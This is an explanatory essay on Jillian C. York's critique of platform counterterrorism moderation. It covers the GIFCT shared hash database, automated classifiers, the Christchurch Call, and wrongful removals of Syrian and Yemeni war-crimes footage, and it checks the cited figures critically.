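# Jillian C. York on Counterterrorism Takedowns, the GIFCT Hash Database and the Christchurch Call

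## York's position and how terrorist content is removed

Governments and technology companies use the phrase "terrorist and violent extremist content" for the propaganda, attack footage and recruitment material they want removed from the internet. The phrase has no internationally agreed definition. Large platforms remove millions of pieces of this material, mostly with software, and since 2016 a growing group of companies has shared digital fingerprints of what its members remove. Jillian C. York has argued since at least 2017 that this effort is opaque and that it removes lawful speech and records of human rights abuses along with the propaganda.

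York is Director for International Freedom of Expression at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American nonprofit that litigates and campaigns on digital rights. York writes in *About Jillian C. York* that she previously worked on research projects at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. Through its project Onlinecensorship.org, EFF collects users' reports of posts and accounts that platforms have taken down. York's book, *Silicon Values: The Future of Free Speech Under Surveillance Capitalism* (2021), draws on years of contact with activists whose posts or accounts were removed. In a passage from the closing chapter, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *‘Silicon Values’* (2022), York recalls once believing that platforms "should not moderate speech" and calls that view naïve. According to the New Statesman, York changed her mind because of "freedom of reach", the speed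 at which hatred and incitement can spread across millions of screens.

York describes companies giving in to pressure over extremist content. Douek (2025), in *The Long Online Shadow of the Material Support Law*, cites York's book on the pressure platforms faced from 2008 onwards. Douek recounts that in 2008 Senator Joe Lieberman asked YouTube to remove every video mentioning or featuring Islamic terrorist organisations, and YouTube declined, citing free speech. Almost all platforms now have broad bans on content related to terrorism or to groups on an official list, such as the US State Department's. York told Ethan Zuckerman on the podcast *Reimagining the Internet* that YouTube at first loosened its rules for Syria, allowing even beheading videos for their documentary value, but reversed itself as the Islamic State grew and Washington pressed for action. In the same conversation, York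 conceded that removing what terrorist groups themselves post would be "a slightly reasonable position", but objected that platforms also remove most discussion of those groups. As a result, people in Lebanon cannot freely talk about Hezbollah, which is on the US list and is also a force in Lebanese politics. In the book, York also criticises platforms for concentrating on Islamist extremism and doing little about white supremacists, a point Karlin Lillington highlighted in a review for The Irish Times.

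### How content comes down

In the simplest removal process, a user flags a post, the post joins a queue, and a moderator compares it with the company's rules. The company suspends repeat offenders for increasingly long periods. York described this process in *Caught in the Net* (2019), a joint paper of EFF, Syrian Archive and WITNESS that she wrote with Al Jaloud, Al Khatib, Jeff Deutch and Dia Kayyali. Moderators work in poor conditions for careful review. Facebook's instructions, which leaked to the *Guardian* in 2017, told them to remove images that support, praise or represent terrorist groups and to leave neutral or critical ones alone. In *The moderation of extremist content is prone to error, causing real-world harm* (2022), an essay for Verfassungsblog, York points out that moderators must make that distinction in a split second while remembering the faces of numerous designated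 people.

Software now does much of the flagging. One kind, called a classifier, learns from labelled examples. Engineers might collect a large number of Islamic State videos, label them extremist and train a model to score new uploads by how closely they resemble that collection. The company decides what score is high enough to send a post to a moderator or to block it outright. Software that blocks content before anyone else sees it is called an upload filter. A classifier can catch a video nobody has seen before. But a news report or a piece of evidence about the Islamic State can look very much like an Islamic State video, and the classifier will separate them only if it has learned to detect some difference between them. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it has. In 2019, Al Jaloud and colleagues wrote that companies had shared neither their training data nor their models and that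 no third party had ever audited them.

They also collected the companies' own figures. YouTube removed 33 million videos in 2018 for all kinds of violations, about 90,000 a day, and automated processes caught 73% of the flagged ones before anyone could watch them. Facebook removed roughly 15 million pieces of "terrorist propaganda" between October 2017 and October 2018, and said that in the third quarter of 2018 it had found 99.5% of such content before users reported it. That percentage covers only material Facebook had already decided to remove, so a company could report the same figure even if half its removals were mistakes.

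The other kind of software looks for copies. A hash is a short string of digits that a program computes from an image, video or text. A company can compare the hashes of new uploads with a stored list without keeping the originals. Thorley (2023), in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*, distinguishes two families. Cryptographic hashes such as MD5 match only the exact file, because any change to the file produces a completely different string. Locality-sensitive hashes, also called perceptual hashes, give similar strings to pictures that look similar. Examples are PDQ and PhotoDNA, which began as a tool against child abuse imagery.

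A toy version shows how the matching works. Suppose the stored image has the perceptual hash

1011 0010 1100

and someone uploads a slightly cropped copy, which comes out as

1011 0110 1101

The two strings differ in the sixth and twelfth positions, so the distance between them is 2. If the company counts any distance up to 3 as a match, it catches the copy. A threshold of 1 would miss it, as would an exact hash. Raising the threshold catches more heavily altered copies (higher recall) but also matches more unrelated pictures (lower precision). With strings this short, chance matches rise quickly. Two random 12-bit strings fall within a distance of 3 about 7% of the time, and within 6 more than half the time. Real perceptual hashes are much longer for that reason, which makes chance matches rarer.

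No choice of threshold solves the problem that concerns York most, which is that a match gives no information about why someone posted an item. Suppose the stored image is a frame from an execution video. A recruiter posts it to win admirers, and a human rights group posts the same frame to identify the killers. Both uploads have the same hash, at distance zero from the stored one. The match is good evidence that each upload resembles the stored image, but judging its purpose requires a moderator or another system that considers the caption, the account and the surrounding conversation.

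The companies that built the shared hash database promised in their joint announcement, Google's *Partnering to help curb the spread of terrorist content online*, that "matching content will not be automatically removed" and that each company would review matches under its own policies. York's criticism of the database is largely about whether that safeguard is enough, given how little of it outsiders can see.

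### From the database to the EU Regulation

The Christchurch attack of 2019 dominates public memory of this subject, but much of the machinery is older.

- On 5 December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the hash database, as Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Big Social Media Companies Team Up to Combat Terrorist Content*, reported that day. The Center for Democracy & Technology, another American digital-rights group, objected the next day in CDT's *Takedown Collaboration by Private Companies Creates Troubling Precedent*.
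- In June 2017 the same four companies formed the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). The date comes from its first chair, writing in GIFCT's *To Stop Terror Content Online, Tech Needs to Work Together* (2018).
- On 15 March 2019 a white nationalist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the first 17 minutes on Facebook.
- On 15 May 2019 New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call in Paris, a voluntary pledge by governments and companies.
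- In September 2019 GIFCT agreed to become an independent body. It named its first full-time executive director, Nicholas Rasmussen, in June 2020. Rasmussen had earlier directed the US National Counterterrorism Center, according to GIFCT (2020).
- In 2021 the European Union adopted Regulation 2021/784 on terrorist content online, which has applied since June 2022 and lets authorities order a removal within one hour.

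Some accounts date GIFCT's founding to 2019, confusing it with the restructuring. *Caught in the Net* makes a smaller error by crediting GIFCT with introducing the database in 2016, half a year before GIFCT existed. The dates matter for York's argument because her objections came before Christchurch.

Christchurch also shows clearly what the two kinds of software can and cannot do. Bromell (2021) recounts in *The terrorist attack on Christchurch mosques and the Christchurch Call* that the livestream stayed up for nearly an hour, until New Zealand police alerted Facebook. Facebook's systems had not recognised it; a company official reportedly told members of the US Congress that the footage did not contain enough gore. Once Facebook knew what to look for, it removed 1.5 million copies in 24 hours, 1.2 million of them at upload. The other 300,000 got through before being removed, and re-edited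 versions were still appearing more than a month later. Anyone who thinks platforms should do without automation needs to explain how they would have handled that many copies.

GIFCT has kept growing. It had 33 members and 408,000 distinct items in its database at the end of 2024, according to GIFCT (2025), and GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists seven new members, including TikTok, Snap and the AI company Anthropic. GIFCT is independent in that it is a separate organisation, but technology companies still run it. According to its *Governance* page, the operating board consists of three founding companies (Meta, Microsoft and YouTube) and two elected members, Discord and Twitch for 2026. Government and civil society representatives advise the board through a committee.

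### The 2017 position

York set out her position in July 2017 in EFF's *Industry Efforts to Censor Pro-Terrorism Online Content Pose Risks to Free Speech*, written with Sophia Cope and Jeremy Gillula. They grant that companies have a First Amendment right to moderate their platforms as they see fit, but they worry about government pressure. American law protects much pro-terrorism speech from the government, so officials press companies to remove what the state could not ban, which can harm users as much as a government ban would.

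They then argue that private censorship overreaches. EFF had found over the years that companies' moderation efforts "almost always result in overbroad content takedowns or account deactivations", and the article's examples include Palestinian journalists and Chechen independence activists who lost Facebook accounts. The examples are real, but they don't show that moderation "almost always" overreaches. People write to Onlinecensorship.org because they have lost content or an account, so their reports show that mistakes happen and what kinds there are, but not how common they are. In fairness to EFF, the major companies could have settled the question by publishing their error rates, and none did.

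The article also gives two different arguments for calling such censorship counterproductive. The better one is that removals also affect people who oppose terrorism. Facebook temporarily banned a journalist from the United Arab Emirates over a post mocking Hezbollah's leader because it contained his picture. A rule that silences a group's critics along with its supporters works against its own purpose, at least in those cases.

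The other argument is that removal may not reduce terrorism at all. Cope, York and Gillula cite a former FBI agent, Michael German, who thought suppressing online content was as unhelpful as smashing printing presses, and a Kenyan official who wanted the militant group Al Shabaab to stay on Twitter so that the government could engage with it. They add that banning material can draw attention to it, and that journalists, researchers and intelligence agencies learn from what stays up. This argument has thinner support, since two opinions and a plausible mechanism do not show that takedowns fail. The three mostly argue only that governments had not shown that takedowns work.

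In arguing against automation, they wrote that algorithms struggled to capture meaning even in children's books, which was reasonable in 2017 but is plainly untrue of today's language models. Their point about change over time has held up better. A classifier learns from past examples, while terrorists alter their material to evade it and ordinary users may take up a terrorist slogan to ridicule it. The article also argues that companies should not let software censor users until they can publicly demonstrate that it distinguishes advocacy from satire, commentary, news reporting and counter-speech. This demand still applies as the technology improves, because a better model makes the test easier to pass but someone still has to run it and publish the result.

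### What York and EFF ask for

The 2017 article closes with requests that companies hold back unproven automation, write narrow and clear rules, enforce them consistently, give every user a robust appeal and publish statistics on government takedown requests. By September 2019, when York and Elliot Harmon published the EFF article *Innocent Users Have the Most to Lose*, EFF and several other human rights organisations and experts had condensed much of the procedural part of these requests into the Santa Clara Principles. Under the principles, a platform should publish how many posts and accounts it removes, tell users what it removed and under which rule, and give them a meaningful chance to appeal. Facebook, Google and Twitter had all endorsed the principles, but York and Harmon thought all three were far from meeting them.

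These demands are modest. A company could meet all three Santa Clara Principles while using classifiers and hashes as heavily as it liked and keeping a definition of terrorism that York would reject. This is presumably why the 2017 request for narrow rules still matters. Appeals are also least effective in the cases that most concern York. Al Jaloud and colleagues note that a deleted video is nearly impossible to restore when the person who posted it is dead, under arrest or without access to email, as is common in war zones.

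Whether the remedies should go further depends on how much is going wrong. York argues that moderation systems mistake war footage, dissent and satire for propaganda and remove them, that a shared database can then spread one company's mistakes to others, and that governments push companies towards both through the Christchurch Call and the EU Regulation.

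## Wrongful removals: war footage, dissent and satire

York's claim that moderation systems mistake lawful material for propaganda rests mainly on *Caught in the Net*, a 2019 joint paper by EFF, Syrian Archive and WITNESS. York and her four co-authors wrote it in response to the Christchurch Call, and EFF said it was mainly for the governments and companies that had endorsed the Call. They chose cases in which a platform had removed material under its rules on extremism and explained why each removal was wrong. Like EFF's user reports, these cases cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

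In the clearest case, Facebook deleted a group called "Independence for Chechnya!" in 2017 under its ban on terrorist and criminal organisations, even though its own training manuals listed the Chechen separatist republic as "not violating" the rules. Facebook admitted the mistake. Also in 2017, Cope, York and Gillula described the removal of a satirical post about Hezbollah. Al Jaloud and colleagues add that an Emirati journalist had laid a rainbow Pride flag over a picture of Hassan Nasrallah, Hezbollah's leader, to mock left-wing admirers of the group who overlook its record on gay rights. Moderators had instructions to remove most images showing the faces of known terrorist leaders, and they removed this one.

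The Kurdish example is weaker. The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) is the only group seeking an independent Kurdistan that governments list as terrorist, and Facebook let users criticize the PKK but not praise it. Kurdish activists alleged that Facebook kept removing posts that broke no rule, and one politician who lost a page spoke of a "dirty coalition" between Facebook and the Turkish government. They may well be right, but the paper does not show the posts, so readers cannot tell whether Facebook misapplied its rule or correctly applied a rule the activists disliked.

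These examples also don't fully support the five authors' conclusion that machines cannot consistently tell activism and satire from extremism. Human moderators seem to have removed the Nasrallah picture, and the paper doesn't show that software deleted the Chechen group. The evidence about machines comes almost entirely from war footage.

### What the Syrian count measures

In 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist and violent videos. According to Al Jaloud and colleagues, it then terminated thousands of Syrian channels, including those of the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights and the Aleppo Media Center. They count at least 206,077 videos documenting rights violations that became unavailable on YouTube between 2011 and May 2019, including 381 of airstrikes on hospitals or other medical facilities. One video from August 2012 showed government forces shelling patients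 and staff inside the national hospital in Tafas. The paper also gives a few examples from other wars, including footage of the bombing of a large hall in Sana'a, Yemen, and a video about Russian military equipment in Ukraine's Donbas region.

The Syrian figures come from Syrian Archive, whose co-founder Hadi Al Khatib also co-wrote the paper. Its software copies new material every day from a list of Facebook pages and YouTube channels, which numbered several hundred when Global Voices published *Envision a new war* (2019). Once a month, a script checks whether each post is still at its original address, according to a Thomson Reuters Foundation story in the Taipei Times (2020).

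A script of this kind can detect that a video is gone, but not who removed it. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable*, a 2020 study of how platforms remove evidence of war crimes, says that the missing items include some that users deleted themselves, and the published totals do not separate these from platform removals. In one of Human Rights Watch's examples, the US-led coalition against the Islamic State posted a video of an airstrike on a supposed car-bomb factory near Mosul. The buildings were in fact the homes of Bassim Razzo and his brother, and the coalition took the video down after a journalist asked about it. A count like Syrian Archive's would not distinguish that deletion from a takedown by YouTube.

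The phrase "documenting rights violations" also overstates what the archive can confirm. The group collects everything its sources post, because nobody knows in advance what will prove useful. According to Niezen's *Open-Source Justice*, the group held some three million items and had verified about six thousand, though the rest may well be what they appear to be.

The count also doesn't show which rule YouTube applied. YouTube removed 6.1 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2020, 4.2% of them for promoting violence or violent extremism and 11.4% for being violent or graphic. If removals of Syrian footage followed a similar pattern, many were made under rules about gore, which York's criticism of counterterrorism policy only partly covers. Niezen also mentions that hackers loyal to the Assad government flagged opposition videos by hand so that moderators would take them down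 before investigators could save them.

All of this suggests that 206,077 is too high as a count of wrongful counterterrorism removals. But the count also omits videos that YouTube blocks at upload, because Syrian Archive can only detect the loss of a video it has already copied. Syrian Archive could not run the test on Facebook because Facebook restricts outside researchers' access to its data.

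Human Rights Watch collected later figures for Syria and comparable ones for Yemen, where Syrian Archive's parent organisation, Mnemonic, runs a sister archive. Human Rights Watch also checked the social media links in its own past publications.

| Collection, 2020 | Items checked | No longer online | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian Archive, YouTube | 1,748,358 | 361,061 | 21% |
| Syrian Archive, Twitter | 1,039,566 | 121,178 | 12% |
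| Yemeni Archive, YouTube | 444,199 | 61,236 | 14% |
| Yemeni Archive, Twitter | 192,998 | 15,860 | 8% |
| Human Rights Watch's own links | 5,396 | 619 | 11% |

Around a tenth of this material seems to disappear from any platform. YouTube lost a larger share than Twitter in both wars, and the gap is widest for Syria, at about nine percentage points, or roughly 157,000 videos. This gap is a crude estimate of what YouTube's moderation added, because Twitter also removed accounts, which makes the gap too small, and people may delete videos and tweets at different rates. It is still probably a better guide than the raw total.

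The strongest evidence for York's side is the number of items that companies restored. By August 2020 Mnemonic had helped restore 650,357 pieces of content, according to Human Rights Watch. AFP's *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war* (2021) describes them as YouTube videos removed since 2017. Niezen gives a lower figure, about half a million. Both figures exceed the number of videos that the 2019 paper counted as missing. YouTube often removes and restores whole channels, so the restored videos may reflect far fewer separate mistakes, each of which took down years of footage. Andén-Papadopoulos (2020), who interviewed Syrian videographers and the groups negotiating with YouTube, reports that hundreds of thousands of videos stayed offline after the restorations.

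### The figures from 2020

In an August 2020 article on EFF's site, Svea Windwehr and York wrote, citing Syrian Archive, that YouTube removed hundreds of thousands of videos of Syrian war atrocities every year, and that the takedown rate for videos of human rights violations had "almost doubled" in the wake of the pandemic, from about 13% to 20%.

Both figures probably come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation story of June 2020, in which Jeff Deutch, speaking for Syrian Archive, said that the rate had "roughly doubled" since the start of the year, from 13% to 20%. That is an increase of only about 54%, and Windwehr and York repeated the error in a slightly softer form.

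The word "rate" is also misleading. The 20% looks very much like the share of all videos saved over the archive's lifetime that were no longer online by then, which Human Rights Watch gives as 21% for June 2020. A reader of the EFF article could easily think that YouTube was now deleting one in five new Syrian videos.

According to the same news story, 200,000 videos were missing in May 2019 and more than 350,000 a year later. The total therefore grew by about 150,000, less than "hundreds of thousands", in a year that included the start of the pandemic. But YouTube must have removed more videos than this growth suggests, because videos it restores drop out of the missing total. Adding the 650,000 restored items to the 361,000 still missing gives about a million disappearances, most of them presumably after mid-2017, or over 300,000 a year. However, that sum includes videos that users deleted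 themselves, and Windwehr and York do not make this calculation.

There is little dispute that removals rose in 2020. YouTube announced in March that software would remove some videos without human review while its offices were closed. It later conceded that it was removing more content "that may not be violative of our policies". Dia Kayyali of Mnemonic told AFP that by March 2021 almost a quarter of Syrian Archive's collection was gone from YouTube.

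### Why the footage matters

Human Rights Watch knew of at least ten cases in Germany, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden in which prosecutors used videos or photos from social media to win convictions linked to war crimes in Iraq and Syria.

Al Jaloud and colleagues describe a Swedish case that began in 2016, when the authorities investigated Haisam Omar Sakhanh, a Syrian asylum seeker, for concealing an earlier arrest in Italy. Investigators came across a video, published by the New York Times in 2013, in which he and other rebels shot seven captured government soldiers. The court used posts on Facebook and Twitter to establish where and when the rebels had captured the men, and that they had killed them only 41 hours later, which left little time for anything resembling a trial. Prosecutors asked Facebook to verify the metadata. *Caught in the Net* dates the end of the case to 2016, but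 the court sentenced Sakhanh to life in prison in 2017.

The International Criminal Court issued warrants in August 2017 and July 2018 for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a member of Khalifa Hiftar's forces in Libya. The court wanted him over the killing of 33 people and relied largely on seven videos from social media, some of which his own unit had posted. Alexa Koenig, who directed the Human Rights Center at Berkeley, told BuzzFeed that video from Facebook was "at the very heart" of the case. EFF's *Documentation of War Crimes Disappeared by Automated Tools* reports that Syrian Archive found videos that the court used.

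The ICC's investigators were following the Libyan killings as they happened, so they could save the videos in time. The court usually begins investigating years later. It cannot compel an American company to hand over a deleted video, so it has to ask a member state's police to obtain an order. Investigators also have to know that the video existed. A European war crimes investigator told Human Rights Watch that a post people have seen almost always leaves a trace, because others mention or link to it, but that investigators wouldn't know to ask for a video blocked at upload.

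In July 2019, Nick Waters, who works for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, found a sharp video of a 2015 airstrike in Yemen's Sabr Valley. Amnesty International said the strike had killed at least 55 civilians. The video showed the falling bomb, the dead children and enough of the terrain to confirm the location. It had been on YouTube for years, but it was gone a day after he found it, and YouTube would not give him a copy. In 2020 he learned that the Yemeni Archive had one.

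The harm from these removals can be overstated. A human rights advocate whom Andén-Papadopoulos calls Kim pointed out that only a tiny fraction of the videos will ever feature in a trial, because there are millions of them and very few courts. Some videos deleted from YouTube also survive elsewhere. One videographer from Deir Ezzor said that only 20% of his archive was online, and guessed that Syrians were keeping eight or ten million more videos offline. But he also said that the Islamic State or the regime would have executed him on the spot if they had caught him carrying the hard drive. Others lost much of their work on memory sticks while fleeing. They had used YouTube as their archive because it was safer than carrying the files. In an interview that The New Arab published in 2017, Al Khatib compared relying on YouTube in this way to writing one's memories in someone else's book.

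### Three replies

Platforms answer that they correct their mistakes. In 2020 YouTube deleted more than a dozen videos by Baraa Razzouk, a student journalist in Idlib, and restored 17 after a reporter asked about them. YouTube noted that nobody had appealed. The case reflects poorly on the system, since most people in Idlib have no reporter to ask on their behalf.

In the first quarter of 2020, Facebook removed 6.3 million pieces of "terrorist propaganda", and users appealed about 180,000 of those decisions. Facebook restored 22,900 items on appeal, roughly one in eight, and another 199,200 without any appeal. Total restorations equalled about 3.5% of the quarter's removals. This is only a rough floor for the error rate, because some restorations may concern earlier removals and Facebook will not have found every mistake. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that most of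 these removals are wrong, though it still represents about 222,000 mistakes in three months. Nine out of ten corrections came from Facebook's own checks, which suggests that better internal review would help more people than a better appeals form. Better review might also have saved the YouTube page of Al-Mutez Billah, a citizen journalist, which automated software removed in 2017. According to AFP, nobody could get the page restored because the Islamic State had killed him three years earlier for his filming.

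Some of the removed footage really is propaganda. In the al-Werfalli case, for example, members of an armed group posted videos of killings they had carried out. But propaganda can also be evidence. In 2015 a YouTube channel linked to the Houthis, the armed group that controls northern Yemen, posted a silent video of objects drifting down on parachutes and exploding in the air. Human Rights Watch matched the landscape to satellite images and the parachutes to the manufacturer's own footage, and established that American-made cluster munitions had been used in an inhabited area. Partly because of such evidence, the US State Department suspended deliveries of the weapon to Saudi Arabia in 2016, and the manufacturer then stopped making it. The video has since come down. A platform can have a good reason to remove an armed group's channel and still destroy evidence by doing so, so the usual description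 of wrongful removals as "errors" does not fit all of York's examples.

If both things are true of the same video, the obvious answer is to remove it from public view and keep a copy somewhere. Human Rights Watch proposed this in 2020, based on the American system for child abuse imagery, in which companies must remove the material, preserve it and send a copy to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The proposed archive would work like a research library with restricted access, independent of governments and with no duty to alert the police. It would admit journalists, academics and human rights groups as well as investigators. Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed initiative, was building its own archive, the Terrorist Content Analytics Platform, but its purpose was to warn small platforms about terrorist material and help developers train classifiers.

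The main obstacle is privacy law. When Human Rights Watch asked Twitter for copies of removed posts the group had cited, Twitter replied that the US Stored Communications Act forbids companies to disclose users' content to anyone without a warrant. Facebook cited the same law in opposing Gambia's request for Myanmar officials' deleted posts, which Gambia wanted for its genocide case at the International Court of Justice, although Facebook did give preserved data to the UN's investigators for Myanmar. Facebook also said that data-retention rules limit how long it may keep removed content. Some of the people who filmed the war object for a different reason. The videographers Andén-Papadopoulos interviewed resented outsiders who treated their work as free "open-source data", and companies that filled an archive automatically would not ask their permission either.

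The EU Regulation now requires platforms to keep removed terrorist content for six months. This helps police more than it helps war crimes investigators, who often start years later. Long-term preservation has depended on groups like Mnemonic, which copy what they can before it disappears. Niezen describes Syrian Archive moving its holdings to offline magnetic tape, which lasts up to thirty years.

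### What machines can tell apart

In EFF's 2019 press release, York said that it is hard to tell criticism of extremism from extremism when moderating thousands of posts a day, and that automated tools "often make everything worse". The texts she co-wrote go further. Al Jaloud and colleagues called the task "impossible for machines" to do consistently, and Windwehr and York said much the same of algorithms in 2020.

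This was mostly true of the classifiers of the time, but it is out of date as a claim about machines in general. A current general-purpose model can read an Arabic caption, recognise Nasrallah, notice the Pride flag and work out that somebody is mocking him. It could also have checked Facebook's manual for the Chechen republic.

Even an accurate model can remove many legitimate videos when propaganda is rare. In a hypothetical example, people upload a million war videos, of which 1% are propaganda. A model that classifies both kinds correctly 99% of the time will flag 9,900 of the 10,000 propaganda videos, but also 9,900 of the 990,000 legitimate ones. Half of the videos it removes are then legitimate, even though the platform could truthfully report 99% accuracy. Human review of the flagged videos would catch many of these mistakes, but YouTube partly suspended that review in 2020.

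The other difficulty is that a model applies whatever rule the company gives it. Under Facebook's old instruction to remove most pictures of terrorist leaders' faces, a more accurate model would only have found the Nasrallah picture sooner. Software can pick out likely evidence, and Syrian Archive uses machine learning to search its collection for cluster munitions. A platform could use the same technique to send such videos to a reviewer or an archive, but only if its rules allowed it.

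## The shared hash database: does one company's mistake spread?

York and Svea Windwehr make four arguments against the database in *One Database to Rule Them All*, the August 2020 article on EFF's site that also contained the Syrian takedown figures. First, a company that wrongly labels a video as terrorist passes the mistake on to the others that use it. Second, nobody outside the companies can inspect the database's contents. Third, companies decide who is a terrorist by looking at official lists that consist mainly of Islamist organisations, so the mistakes fall hardest on Muslims and Arabs. Fourth, industry holds the real power in GIFCT, while governments sit on its advisory committee and can press for removals out of public view.

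They call the result a "content cartel", a term the legal scholar Evelyn Douek had coined six months earlier. In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, Douek (2020) used it for arrangements in which platforms jointly remove content or users "without adequate oversight", with GIFCT as a leading example. Douek wanted platforms to keep cooperating, because competition alone cannot solve some problems. On this point, the essay cites York and Ethan Zuckerman's observation that decentralising the internet would curb the power of platform owners but leave nobody able to remove illegal content.

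### How a mistake would spread

Members label the hashes they add to the database, and Windwehr and York argue that a wrong label "echoes across social media platforms". Their example is Syrian war footage that YouTube's software has misclassified as propaganda. If YouTube shared the hashes, they write, the footage could disappear permanently from several platforms.

GIFCT answers that a hash does not remove anything by itself. A diagram in GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) shows a second platform finding a match, sending it to a human reviewer and then acting under its own policies. The diagram describes good practice, but members don't have to follow it. GIFCT says on its database page that it does not dictate how members use the hashes.

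Brian Fishman, who then worked on counterterrorism at Facebook, replied to the criticism in August 2020. He said that Facebook reviewed every hash it took from the database, that members did not have to treat hashes the same way, and that Facebook's internal systems removed far more content than the shared hashes did. If he is right, a mistake by YouTube would not spread automatically to Facebook, and most of Facebook's own mistakes would not involve GIFCT.

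The article's warning that one database might decide what people can say "across the entire Internet" was also too strong. GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, but its list of companies and platforms using the database or connecting to it has only 23 names, with Facebook, Instagram and their parent Meta counted separately. None of the seven companies that joined in 2025 is on the list, and X, formerly Twitter, left that year.

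Fishman's reply works less well for small platforms. Courtney Radsch of the Committee to Protect Journalists recalled in Just Security's *GIFCT* (2020) that a small company at a 2019 GIFCT event asked for a "plug-and-play" list of hashes because it could not moderate content itself. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) still described smaller platforms as less able to review what lies behind a shared signal. A small platform could now have a language model read the caption and account history for each match, which should cost far less than hiring moderators, but it is unknown how many do this.

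Douek recounts that in 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that fights child abuse imagery, mistakenly added the cover of the Scorpions' album *Virgin Killer* to its shared database. Internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia entry, and most British users could not edit Wikipedia at all. Windwehr and York do not identify a comparable case from GIFCT's database. This is only weak evidence that there are none, since people whose posts are removed because of a match may not be told why.

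The harm depends on the number of wrong entries, how often people post those items lawfully, and how many of the posts human reviewers let through. If 0.5% of the 408,000 distinct items in the database at the end of 2024 should not be there, it had 2,040 wrong entries. That rate is made up for the example, because GIFCT does not publish one. If ten platforms check uploads against the database, and people lawfully post each wrongly listed item five times a year on each platform, 102,000 lawful posts a year match a wrong entry. If human reviewers let nine out of ten of these posts through, the platforms block the other 10,200.

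| Platforms removing matches without review | Lawful posts removed per year |
|---|---|
| None | 10,200 |
| 3 of 10 | 37,740 |
| All 10 | 102,000 |

The damage from the same 2,040 mistakes varies tenfold depending on what members do with a match. The figure in the middle row is probably too high, because the small platforms most likely to skip review also receive fewer uploads. But reviewers may be less reliable than the example assumes, because someone who can see that another company has labelled a video as terrorist recruitment may be inclined to agree.

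The table also leaves out correct entries, which may do more harm than the wrong ones because they also match lawful reposts. If people repost 1% of the 405,960 correctly listed items for lawful purposes, that makes about 4,060 items, twice the number of wrong entries. Correcting the labels would not help with these items, since their labels are already right. Windwehr and York focus on misclassification, but their argument is stronger if it includes lawful copies of real propaganda.

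GIFCT has at least made mistakes easier to correct. In 2020, according to Just Security, members could flag disagreement with a hash, but nobody could remove one. Members can now withdraw hashes they contributed, and GIFCT reports that a clean-up in 2024 slightly reduced the number of hashes. Members can also record whether they agree with a hash's labels and whether they think it belongs in the database, and all participating companies can see their responses.

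Members rarely give a second opinion on each other's hashes. GIFCT (2024) counted about 45,000 hashes with one at the end of 2023, roughly 2% of the total, and the share was still about 2% two years later. For the rest, the database records only the judgment of the company that added the hash. Most second opinions agreed with the original company, and most disagreements were about the label. In the few cases where a member thought an item did not belong at all, the dispute was usually over whether a terrorist or violent extremist group had produced it, which is the sort of mistake York worries about. The high rate of agreement is reassuring only if members choose which hashes to comment on more or less at random, and GIFCT does not explain how they choose.

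### Whose content the database holds

The complaint about bias was well founded in 2020. The database originally accepted only images and videos from entities on a UN sanctions list covering al-Qaida and the Islamic State. *Human Rights Assessment* (Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan, 2021), which GIFCT commissioned from the consultancy BSR, found a disproportionate focus on Islamist extremist content across the counterterrorism field and concluded that this focus affected GIFCT's impact on human rights. In *HRIA Response Letter by Nick Rasmussen*, GIFCT's director accepted the point and described a review of the database's criteria as part of the effort to address it (Rasmussen, 2021).

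Windwehr and York mention the UN and US State Department lists together without making clear that the database started from the UN's. Hezbollah and the PKK are on the American list but not the UN's, so their material did not qualify under the database's original criteria. Facebook removed the Nasrallah picture and Kurdish posts under its own rules, so those removals are not evidence about the database.

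GIFCT has since widened the criteria several times. In 2019 it added footage that attackers film or livestream themselves, and after a review in 2021 it added attackers' manifestos and branded publications. It no longer follows any single government's list. Members can now also label content by behaviour, such as recruitment or the glorification of terrorist acts. Allison-Hope and colleagues had recommended basing the definition on behaviour instead of groups.

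This partly answers the charge of bias, but it creates a problem that critics also foresaw. Radsch wrote in Just Security that the founding companies had promised before the launch to use the database only for extremely limited purposes. A fixed list of groups is biased, but it is narrow and anyone can read it. A behavioural standard can cover a white supremacist who belongs to no listed group, but somebody has to decide what counts as glorification. Radsch considered glorification one of the most ambiguous categories when it made up 72% of the database. At the end of 2025 it made up about 76% of the hashes with a behavioural label.

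Tech Against Terrorism's *The Terrorist Content Analytics Platform and Transparency by Design*, a direct November 2020 reply to Windwehr and York, proposed keeping the lists and using more of them. The first version of its platform would cover only official, branded content from groups that governments or international bodies had designated, including the far-right groups National Action and Blood and Honour. This fits York's demand for narrow rules better than GIFCT's approach does, but it leaves governments to decide who is a terrorist, which she and Windwehr objected to.

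Footage of attacks is easier to define. GIFCT activated its incident-response system 14 times in 2025, but only two activations, after stabbings in Pirkkala, Finland, and Odintsovo, near Moscow, allowed members to share hashes of the attackers' footage. The others mostly involved sharing information. According to Douek, GIFCT's larger capacity after Christchurch was credited with keeping a livestream of the 2019 attack in Halle, Germany, from going viral. Lawful reposts of such footage can still match a hash, but there is much less room for argument about whether the footage belongs in the database.

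It is hard to tell how far the balance has shifted. About 169,000 of the database's 2.4 million hashes, or 7%, come from the far-right attacks in Christchurch, Buffalo and Halle. That is a minimum for the far-right share, because other far-right material may carry only a behavioural label. In 2020 Radsch put the right-wing share at nearly 9%. GIFCT also had voluntary ideology labels, including "white supremacy", "Hindutva" and "Islamist extremism", which would have settled the question if members had used them. Only 7% of hashes had an ideology label at the end of 2023, and GIFCT left these labels out when it described its labelling in the next two annual reports.

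Adding far-right content also doesn't help a Syrian journalist whose footage resembles Islamic State content in the database. It makes the database more even-handed but doesn't reduce the number of mistakes that affect Arabic speakers.

### Who runs GIFCT

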